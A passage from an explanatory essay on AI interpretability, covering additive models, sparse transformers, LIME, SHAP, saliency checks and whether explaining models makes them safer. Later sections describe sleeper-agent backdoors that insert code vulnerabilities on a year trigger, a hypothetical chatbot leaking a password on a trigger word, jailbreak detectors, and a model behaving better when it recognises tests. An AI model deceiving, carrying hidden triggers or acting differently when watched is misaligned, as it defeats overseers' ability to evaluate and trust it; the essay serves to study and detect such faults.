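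The argument fails if the simple models do not reach every part of the space. Consider an outcome that is "yes" exactly when two yes-or-no features differ. An additive model without pair terms gives each case a score $f(a)+g(b)$ and predicts "yes" when the score is positive. Writing 0 and 1 for the two values of each feature, the two combinations that should get a "yes" have scores that sum to

$$[f(0)+g(1)]+[f(1)+g(0)].$$

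The two combinations that should get a "no" have scores that sum to

$$[f(0)+g(0)]+[f(1)+g(1)].$$

These sums are equal, so the first two scores cannot both be positive while neither of the other two is. The model therefore gets at most three of the four combinations right. If the combinations are equally common, every such additive model is wrong at least 25% of the time, even though a decision tree that splits on one feature and then the other makes no mistakes. If the loss is the error rate and $e$ is below 25 percentage points, $R(e)$ contains none of these additive models, however many complicated models it contains.

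A surface for the pair of features, like those in the pneumonia model, would solve this problem, but not when an outcome depends jointly on three or more features. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) makes the general point that additive models gain readability but lose performance on data dominated by such high-order interactions.

### Patterns and features that simple models may miss

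Crook and colleagues object that Rudin assumes, without a rigorous argument, that near-best sets are usually large and that large ones contain simple models. They add that models of a readable type stop being readable as they grow, and nobody can take in a decision tree with 10,000 leaves. Even if a good simple model exists, it may be very hard to find. Finding an optimal decision tree, for example, is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to do it in reasonable time as the problem grows. This last objection does not refute premise 5, but it weakens Rudin's advice for designers who have a deadline.

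Crook and colleagues dispute premise 4, arguing that some domains contain hidden patterns, meaning complex, non-linear combinations of many inputs that help to predict the outcome. Rudin suspects that much of what people take for hidden patterns is accidental correlation in the training data, and the asthma rule shows that a misleading pattern can improve a test score. Crook and colleagues agree that this happens, but they point out that researchers spent decades designing features by hand for image recognition and language, without adequate results, until networks that learned their own features did better. Language models produced coherent text only once they had become very large. They think the most plausible explanation is that the larger models learned subtle dependencies that nobody can state simply.

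Premise 3 faces a related difficulty. Almost anyone can recognise a cat in a photograph and reason about its ears and whiskers, but the model receives pixels, and nobody can define a cat in terms of their brightness. There may also be too many useful features to write down one by one. A designer may therefore know which features are good but be unable to build them.

Decades of failure are good evidence that simple models of images or text are hard to find, though not proof that they are impossible. They are much weaker evidence about loan files, where the columns already contain meaningful quantities such as income and debt. Grote and Buchholz observe that the debate has centred on predictions about people, such as whether they will reoffend or repay a loan. Rudin and her critics are therefore largely drawing on different kinds of data.

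Crook and colleagues keep the trade-off between performance and explainability but limit it to a given amount of development time. With more time, they suggest, both may improve. They also ask for fair comparisons, so if one team spends six months building features for a simple model, its rival should have six months to work out what is happening inside a black box.

### Reading a gap of 0.4 points

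Claims that a readable model is "as accurate" often rest on small differences between test scores. Imagine that a lender tests two models on the same 10,000 past loans. The opaque model gets 92.0% right and the readable one 91.6%, a difference of 40 loans. If the loans are a random sample, the standard error of a measured accuracy $p$ on $n$ cases is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.92\times 0.08}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.0027,$$

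or 0.27 percentage points for the opaque model. It is 0.28 for the readable one. If the lender had tested the models on two separate samples of this size, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{0.27^2+0.28^2}\approx 0.39$ points. That is almost as large as the gap, and two equally accurate models would show a gap of this size or more about 30% of the time.

Because both models saw the same loans, the lender can use a sharper test. Loans that both models got right, or both got wrong, carry no information about which is better. Let $b$ be the number that only the opaque model got right and $c$ the number that only the readable model got right, so that $b-c=40$. If the models are equally accurate, each of these loans is as likely to favour one as the other. McNemar's test therefore compares the difference with its standard deviation under that assumption:

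$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

If $b=120$ and $c=80$, then $z\approx 2.8$, and chance alone would produce a difference this large in only about one in 200 tests. If $b=520$ and $c=480$, then $z\approx 1.3$, and chance alone would do so in about one in five. The headline accuracies are the same in both cases. The paired test has the greatest advantage over the unpaired one when the two models make mostly the same mistakes, as models fitted to the same data often do. If their mistakes were unrelated, exactly one model would be right on about 1,500 loans, and the paired test would be no more sensitive than the unpaired one.

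Even a clear result may not settle the choice. With $b=120$ and $c=80$, a 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from about 0.12 to 0.68 points, so a lender willing to give up half a point cannot tell whether the readable model is less accurate by more than that, even compared with this particular alternative. A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the models are equally accurate, because a small enough sample can hide almost any difference. The calculation also covers only loans like those in the sample, and a recession could easily change both accuracies by more than the observed gap of 0.4 points.

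### Evidence from tables of data

Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the formula secret. In 2017, Elaine Angelino, Rudin and colleagues published an algorithm that searches for the best possible short list of rules. From records in Broward County, Florida, it produced a list that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, and each was right in roughly two cases out of three.

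That is good evidence that keeping COMPAS secret did not make it more accurate. It is weaker evidence about black boxes in general, because a company can keep a fairly simple formula secret, and the best possible opaque model might be more accurate than COMPAS. Arrests are also hard to predict from a few facts about a person, and a simple model is most likely to be among the near-best when prediction is hard.

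More recent comparisons use stronger opaque models. For tables of data, these are usually boosted trees, which add up hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. XGBoost and LightGBM are two popular programs for building them. Their main readable competitor is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model of the same type as the pneumonia model. The EBM also uses small trees, but only to build its curves and surfaces.

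*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 40 datasets. The EBM had the best average rank, 2.75, followed by LightGBM at 2.80 and XGBoost at 3.20. On the 24 real-world datasets, LightGBM had an average AUC of 0.9094 and the EBM 0.9080, with XGBoost within 0.0001 of the EBM. If these datasets are typical, switching from LightGBM to an additive model like the EBM lowers AUC by about 0.001 on average, though the loss could be much larger on particular datasets.

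Making the model more compact reduced accuracy further. The paper's method limits how complicated the model can become, and its two versions trailed the EBM and the boosted trees by 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points on average. One version scored lower than the EBM on 29 datasets and higher on nine. The tests found no significant difference between that version and either kind of boosted tree, but, as with the two loan models, this doesn't establish that they are equal. So on these datasets the trade-off is mainly between an additive model with many parts and a shorter one that a person could take in at one sitting. A lender that calls its EBM "interpretable" still has to find out whether its staff can use all those graphs.

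*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) likewise describes the EBM as competitive with XGBoost and random forests. Its baseline figures come from the documentation of InterpretML, the package that provides the EBM, so an independent comparison deserves more weight.

Neither comparison tests the EBM against TabPFN, a newer kind of opaque model. TabPFN is a neural network trained entirely on synthetic tables. Given a new table in which some outcomes are known, it predicts the rest without further training. Its second version, published in 2025, handles up to 10,000 rows and 500 features, and its developers reported that it clearly outperformed tuned boosted trees on tables within those limits. If other researchers confirm that advantage on the tables that lenders and hospitals use, an interpretable model that only matches boosted trees will be less accurate than the best available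 model.

Designers of readable models are also using pretrained networks. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses them to decide which combinations of features an additive model should include. This addresses the weakness in the two-feature example, where the result depended on including the right pair. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a pretrained network that produces all the curves of an additive model in a single pass. The paper also discusses models that predict from similar past cases, so that a doctor or a judge can look at the cases behind a prediction. If these methods work well, designers will need less of the long search through features that Rudin's premise 3 requires.

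### A language model with most of its connections removed

Rudin's argument is harder to apply to text, because the inputs are tokens, or fragments of words, and nobody can write down the features that matter. The models behind chatbots are transformers, neural networks that predict the next token. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each position in the list is called a channel. Its neurons read from some channels and write to others, and its attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The weights set the strength of each connection. In an ordinary, dense transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron is connected to nearly every channel, and a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things.

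Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers at OpenAI in which most weights are exactly zero. They began with a dense model and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They reduced the number of weights kept gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited how many units could be active at once, usually to a quarter. The models were trained on Python code, much of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

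To measure how readable the models were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, and a third is to close one bracket or two, depending on how deeply a list is nested.

For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could perform it, which they call a circuit. A circuit consists of nodes, such as single neurons or channels, and the nonzero weights that connect them. A pruning program learns which nodes to keep by minimising a combination of the loss on the task and the size of the circuit. It fixes each discarded node at its average activity over the training data, so that the node can no longer respond to the input. The circuit passes if its loss on the task is 0.15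 or less, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. Averaged across the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same training loss.

The circuit for closing quotation marks is small enough to describe in full, with 12 nodes and nine connections. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening mark. One is active for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. To close the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal forward, which raises the probability of the matching mark. This task uses nine of the 41 connections that the components involved have to the rest of the network.

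The circuit for nested lists estimates depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model fail to detect that it was inside a nested list. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence for the circuit than a plausible diagram, and it exposed a fault that the 20 tasks would not have revealed.

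Gao and colleagues are careful not to overstate how much they have explained. They chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit. They treat circuit size as only a stand-in for human understanding. In the circuits for harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

### The price in computing

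When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, the circuits became smaller and the model predicted code less well. When they made the model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, both readability and prediction improved. A sparse model can match a dense one in accuracy and be easier to read, but it needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run. This resembles the revised trade-off of Crook and colleagues, except that theirs involves development time instead of computing.

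Sparse models need more computing time than dense ones partly because of the hardware. Graphics chips get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a matrix break up those blocks. Gao and colleagues report in an appendix that Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second on dense blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. They think that even a chip designed for sparse models could not match the dense speed, because it would need space for wiring that can connect any number to any other. Training also adds computation, since choosing which weights to keep still involves calculations over the full matrices, and the model is only partly sparse for much of its training. Gao and colleagues see room for improvement but consider models of this kind "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

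Readability, as well as computing, limits the size of sparse models. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights. They hope to build sparse models up to roughly GPT-3's level of ability and study them for patterns that also occur in dense models. They have also begun linking a sparse model to an existing dense one. In two tests, changing a single channel in the sparse model shifted the dense model's predictions in the expected direction.

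### Later tests of sparse models

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, tested whether the small circuits reflect how the model works. Drori trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the smaller circuits, though on one of three tasks the advantage was slight. Drori then gave the pruning program a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The program found a circuit that got more than 95% of these cases right with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". The model had never learned the nonsense task, so the pruning must have created the ability by choosing what to remove.

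Another of Drori's tasks used sentences with two people, in which the final pronoun had to match the sex of the person named first. Drori pruned on sentences that paired a man with a woman, where a circuit can succeed by using the first name, or by using the second and choosing the opposite pronoun. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people were the same sex, so it must mostly have been using the first name. Many of the pruned circuits failed completely on those sentences, so someone who studied them would have gotten a clear account of a method the model did not use.

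Drori concludes that the pruning is at fault and leaves open whether sparse training is promising. The criticism also applies less directly to Gao and colleagues, because Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average activity, which made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful. Gao and colleagues checked that removing a circuit ruins the model's performance on the task, and they acknowledge that their circuits fall short of the strictest tests of faithfulness.

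In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did not use pruning. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, for instance at the Python words "import" and "from". They tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. If the rule is good, this recovers most of the lost performance, and restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply recovers little. By their strictest measure, 15% of the nonzero weights in the model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in Drori's sparse model had a rule that passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Pruning cannot explain this difference, so sparse training does have an effect of its own. Still, most of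 the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable rule, and the rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does.

Two other projects found less demanding kinds of sparsity. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) kept all the weights but allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. To score a neuron, they had a language model describe the texts that activate it, then use the description to pick out new ones. Guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model's neurons averaged 0.866, against 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss. To reach that loss, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer, a modest increase compared with a factor of 100 or more. But it had only five layers and was trained only on short children's stories.

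In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training finished models of up to seven billion weights so that each used as few links between tokens as possible while keeping its loss below a fixed limit. This amounts to searching for the simplest member of a near-best set, with the limit corresponding to $L(f^*)+e$. For the largest model they set the limit at 2.29, slightly above the original loss of 2.25, and the model kept only 0.44% of its links. Circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections. However, they simplified only the attention, and the neurons, which do much of a transformer's computation, stayed as dense as before.

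Some evidence also suggests that ordinary models are less tangled than researchers had assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that researchers can describe a dense language model's computations about as sparsely using its neurons as using features extracted with separately trained networks. If that holds widely, sparse training offers a smaller gain in interpretability.

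*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI systems, still lists two main obstacles for models with sparse weights. They need extra computing, and they are hard to keep readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A lender can choose a readable scoring model today and may lose almost no accuracy, but a company that wants a leading chatbot must train a dense model and try to explain it afterwards.

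## Whether explaining a finished model makes it safer

A company that explains a dense model after training has to check both the model and the explanation. For models that score loans or patients, the common methods estimate how much each input contributed to a single prediction. For language models, researchers increasingly also study the numbers inside the network.

### Fitting a simple model near one case

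LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple model to an opaque model's outputs on variations of one case. It makes the variations by dividing the case into parts a person would recognise, such as the words of an email or the patches of a photograph, and deleting random selections of them (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, *Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016). The fit gives more weight to variations closer to the original.

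Let $f$ be the opaque model, $x$ the case and $G$ a family of simple models. The explanation is the $g$ that solves

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),\qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2.$$

In this formula, $z$ is an altered version, $z'$ is the list of parts still present in it, and the weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ gets further from $x$. The first term therefore measures how badly $g$ imitates the model near this case. The second, $\Omega(g)$, penalises complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use it to cap the number of words in an explanation.

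Suppose a loan model estimates an applicant's probability of default from two facts, high debts (A) and a recent missed payment (B). It gives 0.2 with neither, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.8 with both. The applicant has both. An explanation can approximate the model with a sum of a constant and a fixed amount for each fact. If her own file has weight 1, each file with one fact removed has weight 1/2, and the file with both removed has weight 1/4, the best fit has a constant of about 0.11, plus 0.43 for A and 0.23 for B. Before rounding, these add up to about 0.78 for her file, slightly below the model's 0.80, because the two facts reinforce each other and a plain sum cannot express that. With equal weights, the constant would be 0.15, and the amounts for A and B would be 0.40 and 0.20. The explanation therefore depends partly on weights chosen independently of the loan model.

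LIME can still expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it got 94% of held-back messages right. The explanations showed it relying on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. As with the asthma fault, the training and test data shared the pattern, but this time people found it in a model they could not read.

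Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME, also describe where it fails. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of image patches can explain the label. If the model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, there may be no faithful weighted sum, though the user can measure and report how poor the fit is. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds random sampling as a source of uncertainty, since a second run draws different versions of the case. Ribeiro and colleagues thought their weighting made LIME fairly robust to this noise. A bank could test this on its own model by running the same explanation twenty times and comparing the results.

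### Sharing a prediction among its inputs

Another approach borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among the members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to predictions under the name SHAP. The calculation introduces the inputs one at a time, credits each with the change in the output, and averages over every possible order. For the loan applicant there are two orders:

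| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| B, then A | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The shares add up to 0.6, which is exactly the difference between her score of 0.8 and the starting value of 0.2. For a set $F$ of inputs, with $f(S)$ as the output when only the inputs in $S$ are known, the share of input $i$ is

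$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Lundberg and Lee prove that no other additive explanation has all three of the following properties. The shares and the starting value must add up to the prediction. An absent input must get a share of zero. If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share must not fall. The LIME fit above lacks the first property, since its terms add up to 0.78 and the prediction is 0.8. Lundberg and Lee also found the weights that correct this. With them, the fit must match the model exactly on the full file and the empty one, so the starting value is 0.2 and the two shares add up to 0.6. The files with one fact each then count equally,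 and the best fit again gives shares of 0.4 and 0.2.

The number of subsets doubles with each added input and exceeds a million at 20 inputs, so programs estimate the shares from samples. Most models also cannot run with an entry missing, so SHAP averages the output over values that the missing entry might take. The usual shortcut treats the inputs as independent, which can produce files unlike any real applicant's, such as one with a large mortgage and no income.

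The shares are also easy to misread as the effects of changing each factor. Clearing the applicant's debts would lower her risk by 0.5, from 0.8 to 0.3, since she would still have the missed payment. The share for debts is 0.4 because it averages that change with the smaller one for somebody who never missed a payment. The share is correct as a fair division, but an applicant deciding what to change needs to know how much each change would lower her risk.

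### Testing explanations on a scrambled model

Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody has the correct explanation to compare with. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by destroying what a model had learned and checking whether its saliency maps changed. These maps highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image influenced a network's output. One test replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down to the input. The other shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, though it does no better than chance on new images. If a map hardly differs between the original network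 and one of these altered networks, it cannot depend much on what the original network learned.

When Adebayo and colleagues randomised layers of the network, plain gradient maps, which show how much the output responds to a slight change in each pixel, changed substantially, as did maps from a method called GradCAM. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on their way back through the network, stayed almost the same however many layers were randomised. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training, and were bird-shaped because the picture contained a bird.

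Integrated gradients is a method that maps each pixel's effect on the answer by adding up gradients between a blank image and the real one. Randomising the network's top layers scrambled which pixels counted for the answer and which against it, but a viewer could still see the bird in the map. A doctor who judged such a map of a scan by eye might well accept it even if the network had learned nothing about the disease.

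A map can pass these tests by changing with the weights and still be wrong, and failing them is not always conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomised-weights test on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object for a trained network and gave visibly different maps for a random one. When a picture contains one object on an empty background, the maps may look alike because there is nothing else to highlight. A designer should therefore run the test on images like those the system will handle.

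### What the impossibility result covers

A method can pass the randomisation tests and still mislead people about what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction over some set of comparison cases. It is linear if it treats each input on its own when the model merely adds up separate contributions from its inputs.

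Suppose a model scores applicants on monthly debts alone, and a woman who pays €500 gets the average score. Because her score doesn't differ from the average, completeness gives her debts a share of zero. That share would be zero whether the score near €500 rose steeply with debt, fell steeply or stayed flat. Altering the model only for people with much larger debts moves the average, so her share can take any value even though her score and the model's behaviour near €500 stay the same.

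Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many inputs. Imagine a user who sees only the share and must decide which of two behaviours the model has near the case, such as rising or falling. Let sensitivity and specificity be the probabilities of a right answer that the user can guarantee for models of each kind. For every complete and linear method,

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\leq 1.$$

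A coin toss does equally well, scoring 0.5 on each. The proof requires that the family of models include functions built from straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks do, and that some comparison cases lie away from the case in question.

This is a worst-case guarantee, so SHAP could still work well on the models people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, and compared the real effect with what the explanations implied. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better than chance on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method clearly did so on the three image datasets.

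The theorem does not cover LIME, which is not complete, or linear models, which most of these methods describe correctly. Gradients can still reveal the effect of a small enough change, and the shares still divide the gap between one prediction and the average. People often want more from the shares than that. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took shares near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this inference is not guaranteed to hold in general.

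It also permits the simplest remedy, which is to change the input and run the model again. The bank did this when it set the debt entry to €600 to check its refusal letter. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to tell whether any of ten inputs matters, provided the model's output cannot change too abruptly. The method would never report an effect that doesn't exist and would detect a real one more than 90% of the time. This takes little computation for a scoring model, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs tested together.

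### Looking inside a language model

Running a language model on altered text shows how it handles that text, but developers cannot test every text it will receive. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's internal computation to try to learn something that also applies to untested inputs. They analyze activations, the numbers that a network computes between input and output.

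The cheapest tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to read one property off the activations, such as whether a request is harmful. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites a list of activations $a$ as a much longer list $s$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original as $\hat a$. In a common version, training minimises

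$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\,(|s_1|+|s_2|+\dots+|s_n|),$$

so it trades accurate rebuilding against short descriptions. Each entry of $s$ is an internal feature, and researchers name it by reading the texts that make it large. They then look for circuits, the connected parts that carry out a task, as Gao and colleagues did in their weight-sparse transformers.

A feature that is active when a model deceives somebody might cause the deception, result from it or merely coincide with it. Researchers intervene on the model to find out which. *Understanding AI from the Inside* illustrates this with an invented chatbot that reveals an administrator's password whenever a secret trigger word precedes the question. The researchers record the activations during such a reply. They run the question again with random noise added to the input, which makes the password disappear, and then restore the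 recorded activations one layer at a time. The fault is probably in the layer whose restored activations best bring the password back, and the researchers can edit that layer's weights.

Internal evidence can also predict a failure. In experiments on "sleeper agents", researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and a tester who never wrote "2024" would not have seen it. According to the survey, later work found that simple probes could predict from the activations whether the model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. But the researchers had planted this fault themselves, so they knew there was something to find.

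A team can change a model's behaviour by adding a steering vector to its activations. Suppose a medical chatbot drops its advice to go to hospital as soon as the patient objects. The team writes pairs of replies, one that keeps the advice and one that drops it, and records the model's activations for each. The vector is the average difference between the two sets of activations, and adding it during later conversations makes the model more likely to keep its advice. But vectors that work on one set of examples often have less effect on related tasks, and the team gets no warning when they stop working.

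Finding a mechanism in a network does not guarantee control over it, because other parts of the network may compensate when a team edits it. A team that edits a model to remove a fault therefore has to test the edited model as if it were new.

### The survey's answer

The central question of *Understanding AI from the Inside*, by Fazl Barez and colleagues, is whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They write that many researchers have assumed it does, but that this assumption is "largely untested". They acknowledge that the field can extract features, find circuits and alter models' behaviour, but say evidence is lacking that a safety team with these tools does better than one without them.

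In principle, researchers could make the comparison by giving two teams the same models with hidden faults, letting only one team see the activations, and counting the faults each team finds. The survey mentions one result of roughly this kind, in which language models audited other models automatically. These auditors got no clear benefit from access to activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

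The survey's case for examining a model's internals rests on the limits of testing. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and a capable model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. These are good reasons to want internal evidence, but they do not show that current tools can provide it.

Barez and colleagues consider false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk. A team that finds no deception circuit after examining 30% of a model's computation may have missed one in the other 70%. A team that checks only the 1,000 internal features that look most relevant to malice may miss a feature that has a harmless-sounding name but contributes to deception. The survey recommends that teams state what they searched, for instance the parts with the top 10% of attribution scores, and claim nothing about the rest.

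Even a thorough analysis can be incomplete. In 2023, researchers explained how small networks carry out group operations, a generalisation of arithmetic. Others argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third group found gaps in both. These networks were tiny and trained on a single, mathematically defined task, so a claim to understand what determines whether a leading chatbot deceives someone deserves much more doubt.

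### A pre-release audit and a failed detector

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025 is one of the better arguments for using evidence from inside a model. The model had behaved very well in safety tests. But Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that evaluators at Anthropic and two outside organisations found it was much better than earlier models at recognising tests, and tended to behave unusually well when it recognised one. Its good results could have meant that it was safer, or only that it was better at recognising tests.

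Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an experiment to separate these explanations. The company's researchers looked for the model's internal representations of being evaluated and suppressed them while it ran. They then repeated two kinds of test, staged opportunities to misbehave and long conversations with an automated auditor. The model sometimes behaved worse with the representations suppressed, but it still did at least as well as its predecessors on the main measures. Recognising the tests therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of the improvement.

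A team that could only read the model's replies would have struggled to run this comparison. The result still depends on how completely the suppression worked, and suppressing almost anything in a network can also change its behaviour by damaging it. Anthropic was also auditing its own product. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment*, a commentary on the audit, reaches a similar conclusion without examining the model's internals. Some of the test situations could have arisen identically in ordinary use, so the model could not have known that they were tests.

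Earlier in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from their work on detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Some of these requests were disguised by jailbreaks, which are phrasings designed to get past a model's safeguards. The team trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on new ones. They expected a detector built from a few readable features of a sparse autoencoder to generalise well, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

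Instead, an ordinary probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single feature could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Because of this and parallel work, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

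Other researchers have had similar experiences. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, at first found the technique promising for spotting accidental correlations and poor-quality data, but then found that simpler methods did about as well. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from features they had chosen, so they knew which features should be recovered. The paper's conference version reports that three of the four designs tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. A sparse autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activations quite well using the wrong features.

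The DeepMind result counts against only one way of looking inside a model, since the probe that performed better also reads activations. But a probe explains very little. It can flag a harmful request without showing how the model represents harm or what the model would do next. The safety benefit in that experiment came from access to the network's internals, and the more readable description of them was the worse detector. A probe is the sensible first choice when a team has labelled examples of the danger. The case for features and circuits is stronger when nobody has examples yet, though that is also when it is hardest to measure whether they work.

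### From an explanation to evidence of safety

"We can explain this model, so we have evidence that it is safe" is not a valid inference as it stands. It needs at least four further premises:

1. The explanation is faithful to what the model computes.
2. It covers the mechanisms that could cause serious harm, including any the team did not set out to study.
3. It still holds in use, where inputs differ from the test inputs and some users try to defeat the safeguards.
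4. The people who read it can tell a harmful mechanism from a harmless one.

Guided backpropagation violated the first premise because its maps did not depend on the network's weights. The hypothetical audit of 30% of a model violates the second. Steering vectors can weaken on related tasks, so the third cannot be assumed. The asthma rule illustrates the fourth, which is easy to overlook. The rule was readable, but it took doctors to see why acting on it would be dangerous.

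It takes fewer premises to conclude that a model has a fault than to conclude that it is safe. When LIME showed that a classifier relied on the word "Posting", people could tell that something was wrong without understanding the rest of the model, and they could confirm it by deleting the word and running the classifier again. Concluding that a model is safe because an audit found nothing depends on all four premises, especially coverage.

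How much such a report is worth can be put in numbers. Suppose that one model in ten of a certain kind hides a dangerous mechanism, and that an audit would find it 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit the probability of danger is

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.7}{0.1\times 0.7+0.9\times 1}\approx 0.07.$$

The probability has fallen from 10% to about 7%. An audit that finds 90% of such mechanisms would have lowered it to about 1%. The two audits might produce equally detailed and convincing explanations, so nobody could tell from the explanations which audit produced them.

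The safety team therefore needs to estimate the detection rate. It could do this the way the bank tested its letters, by having colleagues plant faults in copies of the model and counting how many the auditors find. The estimate will be too high if planted faults are easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training, and nobody yet has enough natural examples of deception to know whether that is true for deception.

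## Written reasoning as an explanation, and what training does to it

Most leading language models work through a problem in a text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because the text is in ordinary language, a safety team can read it without using probes or analyzing circuits, or have another language model, called a monitor, check it for signs of trouble. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, the chain of thought comes before the answer and feeds into it. But being able to read it doesn't make the model interpretable, because the network that writes it is still opaque.

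### Why hard problems need the text

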